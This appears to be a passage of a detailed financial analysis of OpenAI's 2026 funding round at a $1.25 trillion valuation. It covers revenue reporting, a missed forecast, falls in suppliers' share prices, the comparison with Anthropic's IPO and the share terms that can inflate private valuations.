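OpenAI presented the $50 billion figure to prospective investors in the round, and none of them is known to have signed anything by October 8. Anyone who eventually invested at the $1.25 trillion valuation did so after financial newspapers had widely reported the correction, so it is hard to argue that the $68 billion figure misled them into buying.

People who trade the shares of OpenAI's suppliers had less information. For nine days they saw a widely repeated number with no warning that it might have been calculated differently. Mills's original report did not mention gross revenue or an investor's estimate. The Information noted that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures. A private company has no general duty to correct what newspapers write about it, but OpenAI was asking investors for a very high price at the time, and the larger number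 made that price easier to defend.

Investors had good reason to want a comparable figure, because Anthropic's $65 billion is gross revenue and setting it beside OpenAI's net revenue exaggerates Anthropic's lead. But it is easier to convert Anthropic's figure to net revenue, which lowers it by only 6 to 10%, to about $60 billion. Axios had already done this in early September and found that Anthropic would still be $19 to $21 billion ahead of the $40 billion then reported for OpenAI.

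With OpenAI's September figure of $50 billion, Anthropic's lead shrinks to about $10 billion, though this compares OpenAI in September with Anthropic in July, and Anthropic was growing quickly too. A figure of $70 billion put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic's latest published number, so an investor who relied on it would have got the order of the two companies wrong. The comparison was reasonable to attempt, but the $70 billion figure was misleading, whoever calculated it.

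Public accounts would settle much of this. Anthropic's IPO filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is public, but OpenAI's is still confidential. Until OpenAI publishes it, nobody outside the company and its advisers can see how much of its business goes through partners or how it justifies leaving those sales out.

### The target OpenAI missed in the autumn

On October 9, the day after the *Financial Times* report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly because of growth in its business sales. OpenAI had shared this forecast with investors in talks about the round, according to Dina. Within two weeks, $70 billion had been reported both as September's revenue and as a forecast for December, and only the forecast clearly came from OpenAI.

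Going from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months requires 40% growth. This was ambitious, but OpenAI's revenue had just grown 77% in three months, so investors had some reason to take it seriously.

Then growth stopped, and annualized revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on December 3 that, according to one source, this was around 20% below the internal forecast (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). That would put the forecast at about $62 billion.

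That number is close to Bloomberg's. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would be about 12% a month, reaching nearly $63 billion at the end of November. The *Journal* and Bloomberg were therefore probably describing the same plan, which makes both reports more credible. To reach $70 billion by the end of December, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in that month alone.

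This shortfall matters more to the funding round than the confusion over gross and net revenue. The September figure described sales that OpenAI had actually made, though it did so unclearly. But investors who were still deciding in December whether to supply the remaining $9 billion could see that OpenAI was far behind the growth it had promised in its year-end forecast.

The *Journal*'s sources mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as the company had hoped. The explanation is plausible because OpenAI had told investors in August that its growth had accelerated after it launched new models that summer. But a disappointing launch better explains why revenue didn't jump than why it stopped growing altogether, since the older products had been selling so well in September.

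Price may be part of the explanation. Semafor reported in August that cost-conscious customers were turning to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which was pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. Customers who move to a cheaper model can use AI more and still pay less. Some of September's revenue may also have come from large one-off jobs, which would have raised annualized revenue for that month but not for later ones. The *Journal*'s report, at least as others relayed it, does not break revenue down enough to test either explanation.

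OpenAI replied that the industry was at an early stage of realizing the technology's economic potential. A spokesperson said advertising was growing quickly and areas such as cybersecurity offered substantial new business, 박 reported. The company plans to show ads in ChatGPT more widely and is preparing new models for such markets. News.at's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026) reported instead that OpenAI had declined to comment. Both may be true, since the statement 박 relayed did not address the revenue figures.

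Advertising revenue grew quickly, from an annualized $1 billion in August, according to Sacra, to $3 billion by early December. But OpenAI was about $12 billion short of its November forecast, which is four times its entire advertising revenue. If advertising grew between September and November while total revenue stayed flat, OpenAI's other revenue must have stopped growing or shrunk slightly. The reports don't include a revenue figure for cybersecurity.

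OpenAI had about $22 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, the fourth quarter will add roughly $13 billion, for a total of about $35 billion. That would be more than two and a half times its 2025 revenue and about half of the $70 billion that Axios reported in September.

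## How the round and AI share prices affected each other

Because OpenAI is private, investors who lost confidence in it in the autumn of 2026 sold shares in its suppliers instead. Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia fell on October 8 and again on December 4, both times after a newspaper report about OpenAI's revenue. Share prices also affected the round. AI shares dropped during October, and by the end of the month some investors were offering OpenAI less money.

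### From OpenAI's sales to its suppliers' shares

Oracle's share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and Oracle expects a lot of revenue from OpenAI. The two companies signed a $300 billion data-center deal in 2025, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. That is six times OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. Oracle will receive the full amount only if OpenAI's sales grow a lot or investors keep covering the shortfall. News of weak sales makes both less likely, so investors expect less from the contract and pay less for Oracle's shares, even if OpenAI has paid every bill so far.

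CoreWeave is in a similar position, because it buys AI chips and rents out access to them. The chipmakers are linked to OpenAI less directly. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom sell, or hope to sell, processors for the data centers OpenAI uses, and South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips for such data centers. In *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'* (윤, 2026), an analyst at the brokerage Daishin Securities said that if OpenAI's revenue stalls, companies may cut their spending on data centers, which may weaken demand for processors and memory.

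Chipmakers have some protection, since they can sell to other AI companies if OpenAI needs fewer processors. Oracle could also look for other tenants, but it would struggle to replace a $300 billion customer.

### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Some of OpenAI's suppliers have also invested in the company. When a customer spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's products, people call this circular financing.

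Nvidia, for example, committed $30 billion in February 2026, which buys about 3.5% of OpenAI at that round's post-money valuation. At the same time, OpenAI arranged to use Nvidia systems, which either OpenAI or a cloud company that rents to it has to buy. Part of the money therefore goes back to Nvidia, which records it as revenue.

If the whole $30 billion came back to Nvidia through chip sales, Nvidia would have its cash again, minus the cost of making the chips, and would own 3.5% of OpenAI. In effect, it would have paid for the shares with chips. Its accounts would still show $30 billion of sales, which its own shareholders might take as a sign of strong demand.

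At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake that cost Nvidia $30 billion is worth about $44 billion, assuming Nvidia has paid in full and holds ordinary shares. Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI, so both its chip orders and the value of its stake depend on how well OpenAI does.

Nvidia's funding of a customer is not improper. Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment, and OpenAI can spend Nvidia's cash on salaries or AMD's chips. The arrangement works as long as OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. If they don't, some of Nvidia's past sales will turn out to have depended on Nvidia's own money. Outsiders cannot tell how large that share is, because OpenAI does not publish what it pays Nvidia.

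A stake in OpenAI can itself affect a company's profits, as Microsoft's accounts show. According to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026), gains on the stake added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September quarter, after $3.1 billion of losses a year earlier. Ehsan considers the effect minor next to the 48% growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which seems right for a company as profitable as Microsoft.

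### The falls of October 8 and December 4

The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 1.25% on October 8, when the *Financial Times* reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion instead of $68 billion. Wheatley wrote that it was the index's worst day since mid-August. The S&P 500 lost 0.5%. Both indexes had opened lower before the report came out and fell faster afterwards, so the report can explain only part of the day's losses.

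OpenAI's sales had not fallen, but anyone who had used the $68 billion figure to estimate how much OpenAI could pay Oracle now had to lower that estimate by more than a quarter.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s December report of stalled revenue was worse news, and the shares fell more than they had in October. The October figures below come from Wheatley. The December closing figures come from Kiplinger, except those for AMD and Intel, which come from 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026).

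| | Fall on October 8 | Fall on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8% | 12.2% |
| Oracle | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Intel | 5.3% | over 7% |
| AMD | 4% | over 8% |
| Nvidia | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.25% | 2.4% |

The chip designer Arm fell by more than 10% on December 4, and an index of semiconductor companies lost 6.4%. (Broadcom fell 4% in October, but reports of its December loss differ. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), written before the close, put it at 8.1%, while 每日经济新闻 put it at just over 4%.)

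The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report, named Nvidia's delayed quarterly filing as the main cause of the market's fall that day and mentioned OpenAI second. Nvidia confirmed the delay and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An economist at Interactive Brokers told Kiplinger that fear of stricter export controls had "buried" Nvidia's shares.

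A US jobs report published the same morning showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected them to add 90,000. The report may have worried investors about the economy, but it also led traders to expect fewer interest rate rises in 2027, which normally helps share prices.

Nvidia's fall is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI. The falls in Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares are better evidence, because a late filing by Nvidia does not reduce those companies' sales. Yet both stocks fell further than Nvidia's, and Oracle's reached its lowest level in more than three years. These falls were not part of a general sell-off, since Newsday reported that more S&P 500 companies had risen than fallen with an hour of trading left.

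The clearest evidence comes from Asia, where trading ended hours before the US jobs figures were released and apparently before the news about Nvidia's filing. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, opened 1.83% higher on December 4 and was up almost 3% at its peak. It turned negative at about 11:43 a.m. and closed down 5.01%, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026). Samsung lost 6.07% and SK hynix 6.28%. An analyst told Park (2026), in *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*, that US stock futures also turned lower after the *Journal*'s report.

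In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, were up 15% at one point but closed the same session down 7%, a fall of 19% from the higher price.

The *Journal*'s report very probably caused much of the fall, since it is hard to think of other news that would reverse both markets within hours. Even in Seoul, though, the fall had another cause. The Kospi had risen for six days in a row, and an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities told *The Korea Herald* that some investors were simply taking profits.

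The size of a one-day fall is harder to interpret. It depends on how much the news surprised investors, so a bad report that everyone expected may not move prices. CoreWeave's shares may also swing more than Oracle's on any bad day, which would make CoreWeave look more dependent on OpenAI than it is. And once a sell-off starts, people also sell shares that have little to do with the news. Hyundai, the carmaker, lost 3.75% in Seoul, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell more than 9% in New York, almost as much as Oracle.

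The investors who sold Oracle shares on December 4 had learned that OpenAI's $300 billion payment was somewhat less certain than they had thought. They knew no more about OpenAI's ability to pay than the *Journal*'s readers did, so a fall in the share price does not show that the sellers were right.

### How falling shares weakened the round

An investment fund offered OpenAI shares can buy shares in Nvidia or Microsoft instead. If those become cheaper while OpenAI's price stays the same, OpenAI becomes a worse deal even if nothing at the company has changed. The fund may also want a discount because it cannot easily resell OpenAI shares.

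Listed shares had fallen sharply by the time OpenAI received its first $11 billion. Ehsan noted that Nvidia's share price on November 6 was 21.4% lower than a month earlier. The report on OpenAI's revenue cannot have caused most of that decline, because Nvidia lost only 2.9% on October 8, about a seventh of the total.

The investors in a bridge round also care about the price at which OpenAI will later list. In early November some investors valued Anthropic's planned IPO at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion, Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Suppose an investor expected OpenAI to list at the same value as Anthropic. Buying at $1.4 trillion would bring a gain of 43% if that value was $2 trillion, but only 7% if it was $1.5 trillion. At a purchase price of $1.25 trillion, the gain would be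 20%. (The calculation ignores any new shares that OpenAI issues in the meantime.)

On these numbers, an investor willing to invest at a $1.4 trillion valuation in September had good reason to refuse that valuation in late October. Even at $1.25 trillion, the expected gain was smaller than it had been under the original deal.

OpenAI's valuation fell by about 11%, while expectations for Anthropic fell by 25% and Nvidia's shares by about a fifth. Private prices often move less than listed ones because a private company can keep its price and raise less money, as OpenAI did on October 30. Sarah Friar denies that the valuation fell. According to Ehsan, she confirmed the $1.25 trillion figure in a television interview but said the higher one came from a media report, never from OpenAI. Even if she is right, that does not explain the lower fundraising target, which the *Financial Times* linked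 directly to the fall in AI shares.

The two effects could reinforce each other, but not by much. Lower share prices could shrink the round, leaving OpenAI less to spend with its suppliers, whose shares would then fall again. But Park put OpenAI's planned spending on computing at around $750 billion through 2030, and the $10 billion by which OpenAI cut its target for the round is 1.3% of that. If a smaller round hurts the suppliers, it will mostly be because investors take it as a sign that OpenAI will struggle to raise much larger sums later.

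### Anthropic's IPO as a comparison

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. This gave investors a much better comparison for OpenAI than chip and cloud companies, because Anthropic also sells AI models.

Anthropic had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). That comes to $81 billion, the lower of the amounts reported in the press. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a figure also reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) added that this valuation was fully diluted, meaning it counts shares that employees and others have the right to receive later.

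Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised $58 to $64 billion. At $70 a share, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.27 trillion, close to OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation in its own round. Demand was stronger than that plan assumed, but the final valuation of $1.5 trillion only matched what some investors had expected two weeks earlier and was a quarter below the $2 trillion once hoped for. Some professional investors still found it too expensive. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

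In May, private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Leaving out the $81 billion of new money, the IPO valued it at about $1.42 trillion, or 47% more, assuming the May figure included the money raised then. OpenAI's valuation also rose by 47%, from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's revenue had grown much faster than OpenAI's in the second quarter, so one might have expected its valuation to rise faster too. The similar increases may be a coincidence, or investors may have priced OpenAI's round partly by what they were paying for AI companies in general.

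OpenAI counts revenue net and Anthropic counts it gross, so a fair comparison of the two prices has to use one method for both. On a net basis, Anthropic's July revenue was $60 billion, and its IPO price came to about $25 per dollar of that revenue. Investors in OpenAI's round also paid about $25 per dollar of net revenue. On a gross basis, Anthropic's July revenue was $65 billion, and its IPO price came to about $23 per dollar.

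However, the July figure was four months old by the IPO, and Anthropic had been growing quickly. If its net revenue had reached $75 billion by November, investors paid $20 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's revenue did not grow during the autumn, so its ratio did not fall the same way. Buyers of OpenAI's shares probably paid more for each dollar of current revenue and got slower growth.

Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on December 4, while most AI shares were falling. It was their seventh daily gain in a row and took them to a new high, according to 每日经济新闻.

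Anthropic's rising price should have helped OpenAI by making $1.25 trillion look cheaper in comparison. Other AI shares were recovering in late November too. Yet on December 1 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI still could not fill its round. The fall in AI shares is a good explanation for why some investors reduced their amounts in October, but not for why others stayed away during the recovery. By then they probably had doubts about OpenAI in particular, and they may have seen the weak autumn sales figures before newspapers reported them.

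### Is demand for AI weakening, or moving to OpenAI's rivals?

Friar answered in the same television interview that "the demand for AI is real". She cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and rapid growth in the third quarter, but that growth had stopped by the time the *Journal* published its report.

Other companies provide better evidence about demand for AI. Azure was growing by 48% a year, and investors were bidding up Anthropic's shares on the same day they sold shares in OpenAI's suppliers. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, called the stall at OpenAI "arguably the worst news" since the sell-off began, but he told Kiplinger that it was probably a shift in demand rather than a collapse, because Anthropic's revenue growth remained healthy.

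If Lango is right, Oracle has more to worry about than Nvidia, because Oracle's $300 billion contract is with OpenAI, while Nvidia can also sell processors to Anthropic and other AI companies. Investors would also have overreacted when they sold shares in Samsung and SK hynix, whose memory chips are useful to whichever AI company wins.

On the day of the December fall, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, held a press conference on its new forecasts. Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026) reported that the OECD had raised its estimate of global growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, partly because of AI investment. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reported its warning that an AI-driven stock market crash combined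 with persistently high energy prices could cut global growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028.

The OECD does not expect this crash. It forecasts growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, which the crash would reduce to 2.6% and 2.7%. But as *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026) explained, the OECD described much the same process that linked OpenAI's round to its suppliers. Disappointing profits lower share prices and make it more expensive to raise money, and companies then delay or abandon planned data centers. The OECD was particularly concerned because a few companies account for much of the investment and have close financial ties to one another. It added that rising debt and complicated financing arrangements could make a fall worse.

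The OECD's scenario includes high energy prices, so it does not show the damage from a crash in AI shares alone. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, ran a simulation without the energy shock, in which US shares fall by 20%, borrowing becomes more expensive for companies and data-center investment pauses. World output in the simulation was 1.3% lower after a year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion.

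## What a $1.25 trillion valuation means and why the price fell

The $1.25 trillion valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares that already existed, so it assumes that every older share is worth as much as the few new ones OpenAI sold. By early December, investors had paid about $11 billion for less than 1% of the company.

### How much of OpenAI the money buys

At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, $30 billion buys 30/1,280 of the company, or 2.34%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller investments and for the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI first asked for. The $1 trillion column is hypothetical.

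| New money | Share bought at $1.4 trillion | At $1.25 trillion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 0.78% | 0.87% | 1.09% |
| $20 billion | 1.41% | 1.57% | 1.96% |
| $30 billion | 2.10% | 2.34% | 2.91% |

Lowering the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion costs existing owners very little. In a $30 billion round, they give up an extra quarter of a percentage point of the company, worth about $3 billion. In a $20 billion round, the extra stake is worth about $2 billion.

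Dilution is too small to explain why OpenAI held its price in December and risked going without $9 billion. With a further cut to $1 trillion, existing owners would have given up another 0.4 percentage points in a $20 billion round, worth about $4 billion. The March investors would still have had a gain, because the price would have been 17% above March's. More likely, OpenAI did not want to reduce the paper value of existing shares by $250 billion or start its IPO from a lower valuation.

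(The amount raised is slightly uncertain. On November 12, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a social media post that attributed a figure of $15 billion to CNBC. That would buy 1.19% of the company. The *Financial Times* still had $11 billion almost three weeks later, from six people familiar with the fundraising, so the lower figure is safer. The higher one may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.)

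### Down 11% or up 47%

The $1.25 trillion valuation is 46.7% above the $852 billion at which investors bought shares in March, and 10.7% below $1.4 trillion. Nobody seems to have bought shares at $1.4 trillion, so the drop from that figure was a cut in OpenAI's asking price.

Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the new valuation was almost 50% higher than March's $852 billion. Ehsan treats the increase as approximate, because the new figure is pre-money and it seemed unclear whether the March figure was pre-money or post-money. But EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described the March figure as post-money. The two figures therefore cover nearly the same shares.

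The number of shares changed slightly between March and October. In August OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at the March valuation, without outside investors, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). If the company cancelled those shares, the price per share has risen by nearly 48% since March. Any new shares it gave to staff would lower that figure.

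The buyback also shows how slowly a private company's price can change. OpenAI bought shares from its staff at an $852 billion valuation in August, and by the end of September it was asking outside investors for a valuation 64% higher. Its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August, so most of the growth behind the higher price had happened before, or around, the time the staff sold. At $1.25 trillion, they would have received about $3 billion more. A listed company's price would have changed daily over the summer, but OpenAI's stayed at the March level until the company and its investors negotiated a new one, which reflected several months of growth at once.

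### What investors pay for each dollar of revenue

Investors often compare companies by dividing each company's valuation by its revenue. The result, called a multiple, is how much investors pay for each dollar of current sales. OpenAI has two sets of multiples because it has two revenue figures for September.

| Annualized revenue used | Multiple at $1.4 trillion | Multiple at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
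| $50 billion (net) | 28 | 25 |
| $68 billion (reported as gross) | 20.6 | 18.4 |

The multiple falls by 10.7% in either row, because only the valuation changed. Comparing multiples from different rows is misleading. Someone who divided $1.4 trillion by $68 billion in early October, and $1.25 trillion by $50 billion at the end of the month, would see the multiple rise from 20.6 to 25 and conclude that OpenAI had become 21% more expensive, even though its valuation had fallen. The opposite mix would show the multiple falling from 28 to 18.4, which overstates the 10.7% cut as 34%.

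Suppose an investor had believed the $68 billion revenue figure and thought $20.60 was a fair price for each dollar of revenue. At the same multiple, revenue of $50 billion gives a valuation of $1.03 trillion. OpenAI's cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion goes only about 40% of the way there. So either few of the investors who stayed had relied on the $68 billion figure, or they accepted a noticeably worse deal than they had first expected.

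The comparison with March is more favorable to OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was a little over $25 billion at the end of February, so investors in that round paid about $34 per dollar of revenue. By September revenue had doubled while the valuation had risen by 47%, so investors were paying about a quarter less per dollar of revenue. This is probably the best argument that $1.25 trillion was reasonable in October.

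Investors pay 25 times a company's sales only because they expect those sales to grow. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report that Faisal relayed. The $1.25 trillion valuation is 36 times the 2026 forecast and 12 times the 2027 forecast, so most of the case for the price depends on OpenAI meeting its 2027 forecast.

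OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in late November. To collect $105 billion during 2027, it would have to grow that rate by almost 12% every month, reaching around $190 billion by the end of the year. Its plan for the autumn required about the same monthly growth, but revenue stayed flat.

### Why selling 1% is a poor test of the whole

A company raising money privately only needs to find the investors who value it most highly. Suppose twenty funds look at OpenAI. Three think it is worth $1.3 trillion, and the other seventeen think it is worth $900 billion. If the three have $20 billion between them, OpenAI can raise up to $20 billion from them at a $1.25 trillion valuation. To sell a tenth of the company, it would have to persuade some of the seventeen, and the valuation would drop toward $900 billion.

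On a stock exchange, the seventeen could have pushed the price down. Those who owned shares could have sold them, and the others could have bet against the company by selling borrowed shares. An investor who doubts the price of a private round can only stay out. So many investors stayed out of OpenAI's round that in early December it was still 45% short of its reduced target. The price was apparently too high to sell even 1.57% of the company in the time OpenAI had allowed.

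The investors who did take part had their own reasons to accept a high price. Press reports name Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, MGX and Andreessen Horowitz, among others. All five also appear in reports on the March round, where Bloomberg listed Coatue among the firms set to participate. A fund that invested $1 billion in March can value that holding at about $1.47 billion after the new round. If it invests another $200 million and overpays by a fifth, it loses $40 million on the new shares but can report a $470 million gain on the old ones until a lower price appears. This doesn't prove that any of these firms overpaid, and their own investors and auditors would eventually notice if they had. Investors with no earlier stake would have provided better evidence about the price, but the reports name hardly any.

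The valuation could also understate what the whole company would sell for, because its buyer would control it, and buyers usually pay extra for control. Hardly anyone could afford OpenAI, though, so this possibility is mostly theoretical.

A stock market listing is a much better test of a valuation, because many more investors take part and the company has to publish its accounts. Anthropic sold about 5% of itself in its IPO, several times the percentage that OpenAI was struggling to sell. The sale of about 1% of OpenAI, largely to existing shareholders, is far too weak a basis for 24/7 Wall St.'s claim that $1.25 trillion was the new ceiling against which investors would measure every listed AI company.

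### Share terms that can inflate a valuation

Multiplying one share price by the total number of shares also assumes that all the shares are alike, which is usually untrue in private companies. Founders and staff mostly hold common shares, while outside investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with extra rights.

The most common of these is a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it closes down, the investor can take back the original investment before common shareholders receive anything. If the investor's percentage of the proceeds is worth more, the investor takes that instead.

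Suppose an investor pays $12.5 billion for 1% of a company that is equally likely to sell for $1.6 trillion or $600 billion, and so is worth $1.1 trillion on average. Without a preference, the investor receives $16 billion or $6 billion, an average of $11 billion, which is less than the price. With a preference, the investor still gets back the full $12.5 billion if the company sells for $600 billion, which raises the average to $14.25 billion, more than the price. Newspapers would report a $1.25 trillion valuation for a company worth $1.1 trillion, because part of the $12.5 billion paid for protection that the other shares lack.

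Preferred shares normally turn into common shares at an IPO and lose their preference. Some investors therefore also ask for an IPO guarantee, which gives them extra shares if the company lists at too low a price. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2020) uses the payments company Square as an example. In 2014 Square sold investors preferred shares for $15.46 each and promised them a return of at least 20% at the IPO. It listed the following year at $9 a share, so it had to give those investors about two common shares for each preferred share to deliver the promised $18.55 or so. A common share had probably never been worth the $15.46 that investors paid for a preferred one.

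Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used each company's legal filings to work out what every type of share would receive at different sale and listing prices. From this they calculated what the whole company had to be worth for the newest shares to be worth what investors had paid. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the calculated values, and 65 of the companies fell below $1 billion after the correction. About 15% of the companies had given their latest investors an IPO guarantee, and 24% had given investors the right to block a listing at a low price.

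OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of its new shares, as Ehsan noted, so nobody outside the deal can repeat this calculation for the $1.25 trillion valuation. Applying the 48% average would give a value of about $845 billion, which is almost exactly the March valuation, but only by coincidence. It would be a poor estimate because the average covers companies with very different terms, most of them a tiny fraction of OpenAI's size.

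The study is more useful for identifying which terms would matter. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so a liquidation preference might last only a few months and would probably add little to the price. An IPO guarantee could add much more. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improves, according to Faisal.

If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, shares that cost $20 billion in this round would be worth $16 billion. If it had guaranteed that the buyers would at least get their money back, it would then owe them about $4 billion of extra shares, or 0.4% of the company. This would be a cheap way to avoid a lower headline price, and OpenAI has agreed to unusual terms before, such as the conditions on $35 billion of Amazon's money. But if it had offered everyone such a guarantee, investors would have worried much less about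 a low listing price, and the round should have been easier to fill. The round's slow progress is therefore weak evidence that most investors were offered no such protection.

### Prices in the secondary market

Shareholders also sell OpenAI shares to other investors at privately agreed prices on the secondary market. On July 10, about two months before talks over the new round began, these trades implied a valuation of $908 billion, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). That was 7% above the March valuation.

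The $1.25 trillion valuation is 38% above the July price. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 77% in the third quarter, so a large increase was easy to defend at the end of September. But $1.4 trillion would have been a 54% increase in under three months.

Reliable secondary prices from September to December are hard to find. The closest substitute is a bet on the betting website Polymarket on whether OpenAI will reach $1.25 trillion by December 31. The bet uses a price from Nasdaq Private Market, a trading venue for shares in unlisted companies, so a funding round does not by itself settle it, as EconoTimes pointed out on October 21. The bet was still open then, so the Nasdaq Private Market price had presumably not reached $1.25 trillion while OpenAI was asking for $1.4 trillion, which gives an upper limit for October but not a price.

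Secondary shares should be somewhat cheaper than shares sold in the round. Staff usually sell common shares, which lack the protections of preferred shares, and private companies often restrict who may buy, which reduces demand. Even a secondary price well below $1.25 trillion would therefore not show that investors in the round had overpaid. A very large discount would still have been a problem for OpenAI, since investors could have bought from its staff instead.

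### Why OpenAI lowered its asking price

Friar's denial that the higher valuation came from OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the documents that the *Financial Times* saw and with a Reuters report of October 19. According to EconoTimes, Reuters cited people familiar with the discussions as saying that OpenAI was seeking more than $1.4 trillion.

Investor resistance is the best documented cause of the price cut, but it explains very little, because whenever a seller lowers a price in negotiations, some buyer has refused to pay more. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes both the lower price and the smaller round to "limited investor interest", which explains just as little. The harder questions are why investors refused and why OpenAI gave in when it did.

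Some investors already thought OpenAI was expensive in April. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that month that backing the March round, at $852 billion, meant assuming an IPO at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*. An IPO at $1.2 trillion would be a 41% gain for March investors. By October, OpenAI was asking new investors to buy in at $1.25 trillion, which is already above that IPO valuation.

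A buyer at $1.4 trillion needed OpenAI to list at almost $2 trillion to make the same 41% gain. A buyer at $1.25 trillion still needed it to list at about $1.76 trillion. Those valuations seemed possible while investors hoped Anthropic would be valued at $2 trillion. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) reported that by the time of the cut, investors were discussing about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. By early November, some potential investors in Anthropic's IPO were discussing only $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026).

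The *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's revenue fits the timing of the price drop less well. It appeared on October 8, and eleven days later Reuters reported that OpenAI was still asking for a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Prospective investors had also seen the $50 billion figure in OpenAI's own presentation, so they would have learned little about the company from the article. It may still have mattered, because a fund manager who wanted to invest now had to defend the price to colleagues and clients who had read about the lower figure.

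The fall in AI shares on October 22 almost certainly came too late to cause the price cut. US technology stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. Meta had said that it needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had warned of a "scarcity of capital", Young reported. But the lower price became public the same day, and investors had to object and OpenAI had to settle on a new price before newspapers could report it. Weaker AI shares earlier in October may have contributed to the cut, probably mainly by lowering expectations for IPOs. The sell-off better explains what happened a week later, when investors reduced their planned amounts and OpenAI reduced the size of the round.

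OpenAI had also chosen $1.4 trillion without a lead investor. The March round is a useful but imperfect comparison. Bloomberg named five firms that would co-lead its last $10 billion of institutional money, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had accepted the same valuation weeks earlier. A price can hold without a formal lead if a large investor has already agreed to it. In early October nobody had agreed to $1.4 trillion, and the price was lower by the time OpenAI had leads, or nearly had them.

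This fits with what investors may have been offering in September, which was only about $1.2 trillion. If so, the price could fall in October without anything going wrong, because OpenAI had asked for more than anyone was offering and had to give up most of the increase when it needed investors to sign. Nobody has confirmed that $1.2 trillion was an offer, but this explanation requires the fewest assumptions and also explains why the price stopped falling at $1.25 trillion.

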